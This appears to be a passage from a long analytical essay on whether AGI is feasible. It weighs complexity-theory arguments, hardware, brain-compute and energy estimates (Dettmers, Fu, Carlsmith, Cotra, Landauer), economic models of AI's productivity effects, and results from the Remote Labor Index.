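That taxonomy also contains a more general argument against claims of intractability. It assumes that people are entirely physical, and goes roughly as follows:

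1. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language.
2. Suppose that producing such organisms is intractable if P ≠ NP.
3. Then either P = NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here.

Guerzhoy thinks we should sooner doubt P ≠ NP than believe in such an unlikely event. But a simpler response is to reject the second step. If evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, the most natural conclusion is that the problem was never intractable in the relevant sense, which is compatible with P ≠ NP.

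A blind search for one particular string of 1,000 bits would take around $10^{301}$ attempts, vastly more than the number of organisms that have ever lived. Evolution didn't have to search blindly, because partial improvements help an animal survive. For example, a slightly better memory is useful even to an animal that can't talk. The route to human intelligence therefore seems to have been less like a parity rule, where getting part of the rule right doesn't improve the predictions, and more like a series of small improvements that a search could follow.

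One reply is that we may have been lucky. Intelligence had to evolve here for us to ask how it did, so we would observe a success however improbable it was. We therefore can't infer from our existence that human-level intelligence evolves easily, but the reply gives no reason to think that the odds were exponentially small.

Another reply is that evolution had billions of years and a planet of organisms, and an engineer has neither. A process can be tractable and still require far more time and resources than anyone has.

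The argument also concerns a different task from Dr. Ingenia's. Evolution produced human intelligence when there were no examples of human behaviour to learn from. This shows that a physical process can do it, but not that a computer can do it by learning from records of what people say and do.

Children are a closer comparison. They learn to speak and behave as people do partly by observing others, and they succeed far too often for it to be luck. This shows that human behaviour is learnable for a system with suitable inductive biases, so a proof implying that no method could learn it would have to be wrong. It doesn't show that a computer could begin with nothing and learn from recordings alone, because children start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and they can ask questions and try things out.

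Van Rooij and colleagues have established that, assuming NP ⊄ BPP, no fast learning method works on every polytime-sampleable distribution, even when a short, perfect program exists and the method only has to do slightly better than chance. This rules out a universal learner, but no AI company needs one. It is still unknown whether a practical method can learn the distribution of human behaviour, so they are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

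## Estimating whether hardware and energy would suffice

Theorems about intractability describe how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, so they can't tell an engineer whether a particular data centre is big enough. Arguments about hardware and energy are supposed to do that. They claim that AGI isn't physically affordable, whatever the theory allows. Checking such a claim takes four steps:

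1. Fix the target. Say which definition of AGI the claim uses, and whether it concerns training a system or running one.
2. Estimate how much computation the target needs.
3. Estimate how much computation the available chips, power and money could supply, and by when.
4. State the uncertainty in both estimates, which may be several powers of ten.

The claim that hardware and energy would be insufficient holds only if even a low estimate of the requirement exceeds a high estimate of the supply. If the two ranges overlap, nobody knows yet whether the supply would suffice.

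The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimals. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* breaks the supply for a training run into four factors:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{time} \times \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, according to *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*. If 100,000 of these chips ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 20% utilisation, they would perform

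$$8.64 \times 10^6 \times 10^5 \times 3 \times 10^{15} \times 0.2 \approx 5 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP.}$$

That is about what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, a model from 2025.

### Dettmers's argument that hardware has stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for making models run on less hardware. In December 2025 he published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which argues that people who forecast AGI treat computation as an abstract idea and forget that it is physical. The argument goes roughly as follows:

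1. A chip has to bring data together before it can compute anything, and moving data costs far more than arithmetic.
2. GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance per cost in about 2018. Later gains came from one-off features.
3. Linear progress needs exponentially growing resources.
4. Better chips used to supply most of that growth. Now money has to, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".
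5. AGI should also include physical work, and data about the physical world are too expensive to collect.

The claim about moving data is well supported. According to slides from a talk by the computer scientist John Hennessy at Stanford University, a 16-bit multiplication uses 1.1 picojoules, while one access to off-chip memory uses 1,300 to 2,600. A chip that did one multiplication per access would therefore use over 99.9% of its energy to fetch data. If it did a thousand multiplications per access, the share would fall to between 54% and 70%. Designers reduce this share by reusing data and keeping some of it close to the arithmetic units, but the nearby memory has to be small to be fast. Dettmers says it would be easy to build a chip with a peak speed so high that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

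Dettmers's claim about cost is more debatable. Asterisk's figures partly support it, because the number of transistors per unit area at the best price stagnated more than a decade ago, though it is still growing exponentially on the best chips. But chip makers have found ways to get more AI work from each transistor. One way is to use shorter numbers, because a chip can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers faster still. Dettmers counts these as one-off features, and he is right that numbers can't keep getting shorter for long, because a number can't have less than one bit. But several one-off gains in a row can look much like steady progress to a customer, and a forecast that they have ended needs evidence that no others remain.

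An example with money illustrates his argument about resources. If each fixed gain in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, and chips become ten times cheaper per operation between gains, every gain costs the same, say $1 billion. If chips then stop getting cheaper, the next three gains cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. This is a good reason to expect scaling to slow, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

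However, it matters which measure is growing linearly, because a small gain on one measure can be a large gain on another. In the Marcus and Brundage test, for example, a modest rise in reliability on each mathematics paper makes success on all 20 far more likely. We can't conclude from slowly rising benchmark scores that AGI is far away without also knowing what score AGI requires.

Dettmers's conclusion also depends on his definition. He wants "true AGI" to do everything humans can, including physical tasks, so no improvement in chatbots could prove him wrong. Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. leave physical tasks out of their definitions. Some of his remarks about robots also concern whether anyone would want them. He would rather fold his own laundry than have a robot do it badly, and he says that sewing sleeves onto T-shirts is an unsolved problem with little economic value. If he is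 right, companies may not build such robots, but that doesn't make the robots infeasible.

### Fu's reply and the evidence from 2026

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply the same month, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his main points. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu also calls models a "lagging indicator", because those in use in 2025 had been trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect what was possible with clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

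Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 20% could increase compute by a factor of five at most. Suppose that a company manages 40%, which doubles its compute, and doubles it again by moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. With five times as many chips as well, it has

$$2 \times 2 \times 5 = 20$$

times as much compute as before. Only the number of chips can keep growing after that, and it costs money. Fu's figures therefore give a good reason to think that Dettmers called the end too early, but they don't show that growth can continue indefinitely. Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x* reports a more optimistic claim by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take almost seven doublings. Sequoia invests in technology companies, and a podcast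 summary is weak evidence that all seven are available.

Fu's point about lag seems right, and *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives one reason for the lag. When a new generation of chips first appears, a company doesn't have enough of them to serve a larger flagship model to all its users, so it makes sense to use the early chips for training and release the model once the rest arrive. We can therefore infer little about the hardware installed in a given month from the models available that month.

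Dettmers called the improvements from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath are strong evidence against a plateau. But they don't refute his claims about chips, because better training methods and software could also have produced these results, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell how much each factor contributed. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling is still open, since that period runs until the end of 2027.

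Dettmers and Fu disagreed about AGI, but both considered AI useful. When they debated on a podcast in January 2026, Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU software, some of the hardest code there is. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) sums up Dettmers's message as "use agents or be left behind".

### How much computation a brain does

Any claim that hardware falls short depends on an estimate of how much computing power AGI needs. Many estimates start with the human brain because it is the only available example of human-level general intelligence.

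Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of them counts signals. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the low and high estimates are

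$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad \text{and} \quad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP per second.}$$

Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. If $10^{15}$ is enough, a single H100 GPU has the necessary computing power.

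Dettmers (2015) had reached a much higher figure, at least $10^{21}$ FLOP per second, in an earlier blog post, and used it to argue that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, was unlikely this century. *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* finds that his estimate multiplies things that should be added. It counts a separate calculation for every combination of a synapse and a branch of the same nerve cell, although most synapses aren't on most branches. For a cell with 1,000 synapses and 50 branches, that makes 50,000 calculations, whereas handling each synapse and each branch once takes 1,050. The estimate then multiplies by 25 to cover combinations of recent moments, although a program could keep a running summary instead. The critic also accounts for most synapses being silent at any moment, and reaches a figure about 50,000 times lower. The critique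 offers no independent estimate, but its objection to the multiplication seems right.

Such figures also can't prove that AGI is infeasible. If we know how to do a job with $10^{21}$ FLOP per second, the job needs *at most* that much, and somebody may find a method that needs less. An infeasibility proof requires a minimum that no method could beat. Estimating the computation needed to copy the brain's workings can't supply that minimum because, as Rapaport argued against Landgrebe and Smith, a machine only has to match what people can do, not how their brains do it.

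In about 2020 Dettmers went further. In a forum comment under the name tim_dettmers, he wrote that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers. He listed hard limits, such as the size of atoms, the heat that a given area of chip can shed and the speed of light, and expected computers to reach them "within a couple of years". Models would then not improve much further. He thought two more orders of magnitude were realistic, plus another one or two from networks that spread better across many chips. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

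OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, so Grok 4 used roughly 1,600 times as much. That increase, just over three orders of magnitude, is within the range the comment allowed, although much of it came from buying more chips. The prediction that models would soon stop improving was wrong. The comment also used a strict definition, under which AGI makes no "silly" mistakes. tim_dettmers said he would broadly agree with a colleague's less pessimistic forecast if AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average. Current models still make silly mistakes, so the strict forecast hasn't failed, but the physical argument for it looks much weaker than it did.

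### Biological anchors

Running as much computation as a brain does is different from training a system that can use it. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute this training would take, using *biological anchors*, which are quantities from biology that might indicate the amount. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to the industrial revolution's, whether or not it is general.

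The *lifetime anchor* is the amount of computation a brain does while a person grows up. With Carlsmith's central estimate and $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to

$$10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much. If the brain does $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, the anchor rises to $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is still less than Grok 4's training used. If the brain does $10^{21}$ FLOP per second, as Dettmers estimates, the anchor rises to $10^{30}$ FLOP, or 2,000 times what Grok 4's training used.

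Exceeding the lifetime anchor's central estimate is weak evidence that a system has enough training compute for AGI. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about twenty times that much, yet it fell far short of the Hendrycks definition. The anchor assumes that a training method learns as much from each operation as a child does, and current methods apparently don't. It also counts only computation during a child's lifetime, which leaves out whatever evolution contributed by shaping the brain. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only about 5%. She put most of the weight on estimates between the lifetime and evolution anchors, based on how much data it would take to train a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain.

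The *evolution anchor* includes the head start. It counts the computation in all the nervous systems that have existed since the first animals with neurons, which Cotra put at about $10^{25}$ FLOP per second for $10^{16}$ seconds:

$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP.}$$

The $10^{41}$ FLOP needed to repeat evolution by brute force is 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4's training used. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about $4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per joule at peak speed. At that efficiency, $10^{41}$ FLOP would take around 200 million years of the world's current electricity supply. Chips a million times more efficient would still need about 200 years of it. Repeating evolution by brute force is therefore physically infeasible, and will remain so for as long as anyone can usefully forecast.

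But developers can start from human writing and change a design on purpose, which evolution could not do. Most of evolution's computation went to keeping worms and fish alive, and a good design persisted only if the animals that had it reproduced. The evolution anchor is therefore best understood as a cautious upper estimate, which would matter if every shortcut failed.

Cotra's original report gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. The anchors are still useful for showing how much the forecast depends on assumptions. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, a range wide enough to allow almost any forecast, so the result depends mainly on how much weight each anchor is given.

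### Energy and Landauer's limit

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, enough to power about 47 million brains.

This comparison shows that current chips are probably much less efficient than brains, but not that they are too weak for AGI. Dettmers argues that human intelligence is at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't absorb enough food to support a baby with a larger brain, and that digital computers are close to the same limits. But the limit he describes is on food, and a data centre can draw as much power as the grid will supply.

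Physics does set a minimum energy for computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules.}$$

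An H100 uses about $2.3 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation at peak speed, or 80 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. The room for improvement is smaller than that, because each operation erases many bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with the current kind of technology, and by about six in total if they approached Landauer's limit. A commenter on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* estimates that chips are only three orders of magnitude from the limit. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid the limit, but nobody knows how to build a practical one, and the same commenter thinks it is probably impossible.

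Whether two orders of magnitude would be enough to match the brain's efficiency depends on how much computation the brain does:

- At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, an H100 would need about 230 watts to keep up with a brain. A twelvefold improvement would match the brain's 20 watts.
- At $10^{17}$, it would take about 23 kilowatts' worth of H100s, and chips would have to improve by a factor of about 1,200.
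- At $10^{21}$, it would take about 230 megawatts, and even a millionfold improvement wouldn't be enough.

Landauer's limit also gives a reason to doubt the highest figure, $10^{21}$ operations per second. A brain performing that many operations on 20 watts would have $2 \times 10^{-20}$ joules for each one, which at body temperature is enough to erase fewer than seven bits. An ordinary digital multiplication erases many more. The figure could still be right for simulating a brain, since one physical event in a cell might take many operations to simulate, but it would then measure the difficulty of simulating cells rather than of thinking.

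Forethought expects much more from software than from chips, estimating that better algorithms could have the same effect as increasing compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more. But Dettmers thinks the transformer, the design behind most language models, is already close to physically optimal. Neither claim is well established. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so better learning methods must exist, but nobody can measure how much compute they would save until someone finds them.

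### How long compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 400 times Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. At 20% utilisation for 100 days, the run would need almost 39 million H100s. If cooling and other equipment double the power per chip to 1,400 watts, it would draw 54 gigawatts, 57 times the power of Colossus 2. Running it for 300 days on chips four times as efficient would reduce this to 4.5 gigawatts. That is still more than any existing site supplies, but building a site with that much power is physically possible.

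Each larger run is harder to fund. A speaker on the Dwarkesh Podcast puts the cost of renting a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so the 300-day run would cost around $37 billion to $48 billion. The largest companies could pay that. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the year before. If their spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of the world's economic output. To spend that much, the companies would need their revenue to grow almost as fast, so growth in spending will probably slow well before then.

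Memory limits the size of a model as well as its speed. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up a terabyte if each parameter is 8 bits long. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it takes thirteen of them to hold the model, not counting the memory needed for its conversations. Chips exchange data quickly only within a server or rack, so a model that fits inside one costs less to run. Developers can still spread a model across many servers if they are willing to do the engineering. According to a discussion on Nesov's page, DeepSeek designed its V3 model to run on at least 320 GPUs across 40 servers.

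*Model size scaling in 2023–2031* gives a more recent forecast than Epoch AI's. In its scenario for the early 2030s, the largest model of 2031 uses only 11 times as much compute in its initial training as the largest model of 2028, which is growth of about 2.2 times a year. Data also run short, because the 2031 model would ideally learn from 15 times as much text as exists, compared with four times for the 2028 model. The improvement between the two is still noticeable in this forecast, perhaps two-thirds as large as the one between 2026 and 2028, though a new algorithm could change these predictions at any time.

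These forecasts also imply, as Dettmers argues, that the current pace can't last, but they show growth slowing over several years instead of stopping in 2026 or 2027. We can't tell from either view whether AGI would arrive before growth slows or stops, because nobody knows how much compute it needs. A slowdown at $10^{29}$ FLOP would prevent AGI if AGI required $10^{35}$ FLOP, but not if it required $10^{27}$.

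### "Cannot be built" and "cannot be run cheaply"

People who say that AGI is unaffordable sometimes mean that nobody could build it, and sometimes that it would cost more than the people it replaced. The difference is large. Suppose that somebody has already found the right software, and that it needs as much computation as a brain. If Colossus 2 held only H100s, at 1,400 watts each and 20% utilisation, it would supply about $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second. At the podcast's rental prices, the cost of one artificial worker would be roughly as follows:

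| Computation per brain (FLOP per second) | Workers the data centre could run | Yearly cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 40 million | $230 to $300 |
| $10^{15}$ | 400,000 | $23,000 to $30,000 |
| $10^{17}$ | 4,000 | $2.3 million to $3 million |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.4 | $23 billion to $30 billion |

Three such data centres would be enough to run even the machine in the last row. In 2015, the figure in that row seemed to put human-level machines out of reach for the century. The machine would still be too expensive for anyone to use. At $10^{17}$, a machine would cost $2 million a year, which might be worth paying for drug research but would be far too much for bookkeeping. At $10^{15}$, the cost is close to an ordinary wage, and the machine could work around the clock.

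The costs in the table could be too low or too high. Fu's figures suggest that utilisation is often below 10% when a model is running, which would at least double the costs. Newer chips and better software would lower them. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) is far more optimistic than the central row, and gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. That estimate is a guess about algorithms that don't exist yet and assumes they have been refined for several years. Its author admits not knowing the answer.

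The cost per user also depends on how many users there are. Fetching a model's parameters from memory takes so long that a GPU can do about a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so it is efficient only if it applies each number it fetches to many conversations at once. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* works out what this means for a provider. If efficient use takes 1,000 people at a time, and each person uses the service for ten minutes a day, the provider needs at least

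$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}440 \text{ minutes}}{10 \text{ minutes}} = 144{,}000$$

users, and perhaps close to a million to cope with busy and quiet hours. The same model can therefore be cheap for a large company to offer and too expensive for a hospital to run on its own machines.

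## Judging economic effects without settling whether AI is general

A machine that could replace any worker might be impossible to build, or might cost more to run than the workers did. Cheaper and more limited systems could still change the economy, because a customer who wants a contract translated has no reason to care whether the translator can do unrelated work. The machines of the industrial revolution each did a narrow job, such as weaving cloth or draining mines, but together they changed how most people in Britain lived. AI could have an effect on that scale through narrow systems, or through general ones that, like today's language models, are much better at some tasks than others.

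AI's economic effects depend on how much work the systems can do, how much money they save, and how much the work they can't do limits the rest.

### What counts as transformative

Some researchers avoid the argument about generality by defining the AI they care about by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, quote this definition but find that other people use the word much more loosely, for example in consultants' reports on banking. They distinguish three levels:

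| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One important area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, usually with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Long-run measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

At every level, the change has to be practically irreversible, so that even a determined group with knowledge and money couldn't undo it. If a country tried to give up electricity, many people who depend on its hospitals would die. Nuclear weapons changed relations between the great powers just as permanently, although they have only one use.

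Karnofsky's definition matches the top level in the table, and "transformative AI" has that stricter meaning below.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) sets a threshold that is easier to measure, which is AI replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. Narrow systems can meet it. The threshold resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but the charter requires systems to *outperform* people, not *replace* them. A system that was slightly worse than people but cost a hundredth as much might replace most of them without meeting the charter's definition.

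Nobody can apply a definition based on effects until the effects arrive. Britain's industrial revolution took about a century, and an observer in its second decade could not have known how it would turn out. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore define their levels by a technology's *potential*, but people then have to forecast the effects, which brings back many of the old disagreements about what AI can do.

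### A collection of specialised services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes how AI could take over most human tasks without anybody building a single general agent. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the result *comprehensive AI services*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or in other words provide services.
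2. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can do a growing share of it.
3. As it does, each new service becomes quicker and cheaper to develop.
4. Eventually, services cover nearly every task that people want done, including the task of developing new services.

A hospital works a bit like this. No one on its staff can both perform surgery and run the payroll, but the hospital can do both, and it can hire someone when it needs a new skill. Drexler's equivalent of hiring is the automated development of a new service. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he says that this ability to develop services *is* general intelligence, although it belongs to the whole collection of systems and not to any one of them.

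Whether such a collection would count as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection could satisfy it. Marcus and Brundage's bet rules out using ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks, so a collection that could do all ten might still not qualify. The economic effect would be the same under either definition.

A common objection is that integrated agents would outcompete Drexler's services. Someone moving house can book a van, a cleaner and an electrician separately, but then has to notice that a delay to the van affects the electrician. A single agent that arranges everything already has the relevant information. It also suits customers with open-ended aims, such as making money, who may not know which services to ask for. And as Goldfeder and colleagues accept, a system that learns several related tasks together can sometimes do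 each of them better.

Developments since 2019 partly support the objection. General-purpose language models, rather than teams of specialised systems, lead the tests of paid work described below. But companies often sell these models inside specialised products, such as code editors, so the result is a mixture of the two.

The objection matters for safety, because an agent with open-ended aims may be harder to supervise than a translation service, but it only slightly weakens the economic argument. Integrated agents would win customers only by doing the work better or more cheaply, and the economic effect would then be larger than the services Drexler describes could have produced.

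### How much cheaper tasks can add

Economists can estimate the effect of a technology by adding up its savings on individual tasks. Suppose that AI affects tasks that account for 20% of all costs, and makes those tasks 30% cheaper. Total costs then fall by

$$0.20 \times 0.30 = 6\%,$$

so the economy can produce about 6% more with the same resources. (The exact figure is $1/0.94 - 1 \approx 6.4\%$.) It makes no difference to the calculation whether one general system or fifty narrow ones produced the savings.

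The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He assumed that within ten years businesses would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of tasks, by value, and would save roughly 15% on them. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 1% over the decade. The inputs are easier to dispute than the multiplication, because he based the savings on experiments with early language models. If AI instead affected 40% of tasks and halved their cost, total costs would fall by 20% and productivity would rise by 25%. The method also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than savings on existing tasks.

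Multiplying shares by savings works well for modest changes. When the savings are very large, it also matters how much the tasks depend on one another. Imagine a workshop where making a chair takes one hour, half of it for cutting the wood and half for assembly. If a machine cuts the wood for free, the cutters can move to assembly, and the workshop makes twice as many chairs. It can't do better than that however fast the machine is, because every chair still needs half an hour of assembly. In general, if an economy needs every task in a fixed proportion and a share $s$ of the work becomes free, output can rise at most by a factor of

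$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

With $s = 50\%$ the limit is 2, and with $s = 90\%$ it is 10. Reaching the limit requires everybody to move to the remaining tasks. If the cutters can't learn assembly, the workshop saves their wages but makes no extra chairs.

Economists call the tasks that hold up the rest *weak links*. Real proportions are seldom completely fixed, since a workshop with free cutting can design chairs that need more cutting and less assembly. The *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can take the place of another, and it is zero when the proportions are fixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that it is 0.25 in software development, between what AI produces and the human work that has to follow. In a standard model where every pair of tasks has the same elasticity, and $s$ is the free tasks' original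 share of costs, the limit for any $\sigma$ below 1 becomes

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

| Share of work that becomes free | Limit with fixed proportions | Limit with $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 22 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 460 times |

The last column is only an illustration, because an estimate for the steps of making software may not apply to the whole economy. The limit disappears at an elasticity of 1 or more.

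Even the smallest gain in the table, a doubling of output, is large. If AI doubled output over 20 years in an economy that would otherwise grow by 3% a year, growth would rise to almost 7% a year. For that, AI would have to do half of the work, which could be the easier half.

Explosive growth would require AI to do a much wider range of work. If output grew 30% a year, it would rise 190-fold in 20 years. For that to happen, AI would have to make 99.5% of the work free if tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, or about 98% if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25. AI that did that much would have to do nearly all physical work too, and would easily satisfy most definitions of AGI.

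Suppose someone proved that machines could never do a tenth of human work. The proof would rule out AGI under the strictest definitions and make decades of explosive growth very unlikely, but output could still rise tenfold. It might rise even more, because these limits assume that people never get better at the remaining work.

### How quickly ability becomes economic change

These limits describe an economy that has already reorganised around AI, and reorganising takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal". They use the word to mean that AI is a tool rather than something like a separate species, not that its effects will be small. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

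Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages:

1. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early users try the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves.
4. People and institutions adapt, and software might eventually become personal to each user.

Delays can occur at every stage, and a model's test results don't show whether anyone has made a useful product from it. In the OpenAI paper *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change.

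In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think that if a company declared it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently. They also say that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects.

They are probably right about declarations, as the reaction to Brockman's and Huang's showed. The claim about thresholds is harder to defend, because weak links can make the last gaps in AI's abilities the most important. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, raising the share of work AI can do from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output from 10 times its original level to 100 times. A system that closed several gaps at once could therefore have much larger effects than a slightly less capable predecessor, although businesses would still need time to adopt it.

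*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect the gaps to close gradually. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on over 6,000 tasks. The study found mostly broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of abilities jumping suddenly on narrow groups of tasks. All the tasks involve text and are ones language models can attempt, so the result may not hold for the work that is hardest for AI.

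Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has drawn some strong disagreement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

A better reply is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's point that AI could spread much faster than electricity did because it connects to information technology that is already in place. A factory had to install wiring and motors to use electricity, while an office can start using a new model the day it comes out.

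People who expect rapid automation can also reply that AI may do much of the adapting itself. Suppose an insurer takes five years to adopt a new technology because its staff have to rewrite old software, document procedures and retrain one another. A system that could do those jobs might cut that to one year. But some delays come from waiting for other people's permission or trust, and more intelligence wouldn't necessarily shorten those. For example, a regulator may want two years of claims data before it lets the insurer's system reject a claim.

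This reply depends on AI having broad abilities, because adapting a business involves many kinds of work. Anyone who thinks general AI is far away should therefore find the reply less convincing and expect AI to spread at closer to the usual speed.

### Evidence of competence at paid work

Tests that use real work show what AI systems could do if people used them for that work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, 207 of them bought as completed work from freelancers and 33 from elsewhere. They include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9 hours. The median cost was $200 and the average was about $633.

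An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The index leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

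When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best system automated 2.5% of its projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder. The three models still led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in July 2026, but it did not yet include GPT-6 Astra.

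Some of the increase probably came from a better harness. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project. The new ones allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The new results are still real, because a business would also use the best setup it could get, but they don't measure improvement in the models alone.

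A 15.8% automation rate might save a client very little. Suppose that a client always tries Fable 5 first and hires a professional when it fails. If the successes are spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, the client avoids paying for

$$0.158 \times \$633 \approx \$100$$

of professional work per project on average. If the AI used its whole $150 budget each time, the client would lose $50 per project. The client would need an automation rate of about 24% to break even, and a higher one after paying somebody to check the work.

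Checking AI work can be difficult. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did.

The results are also uneven. Systems did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled musician.

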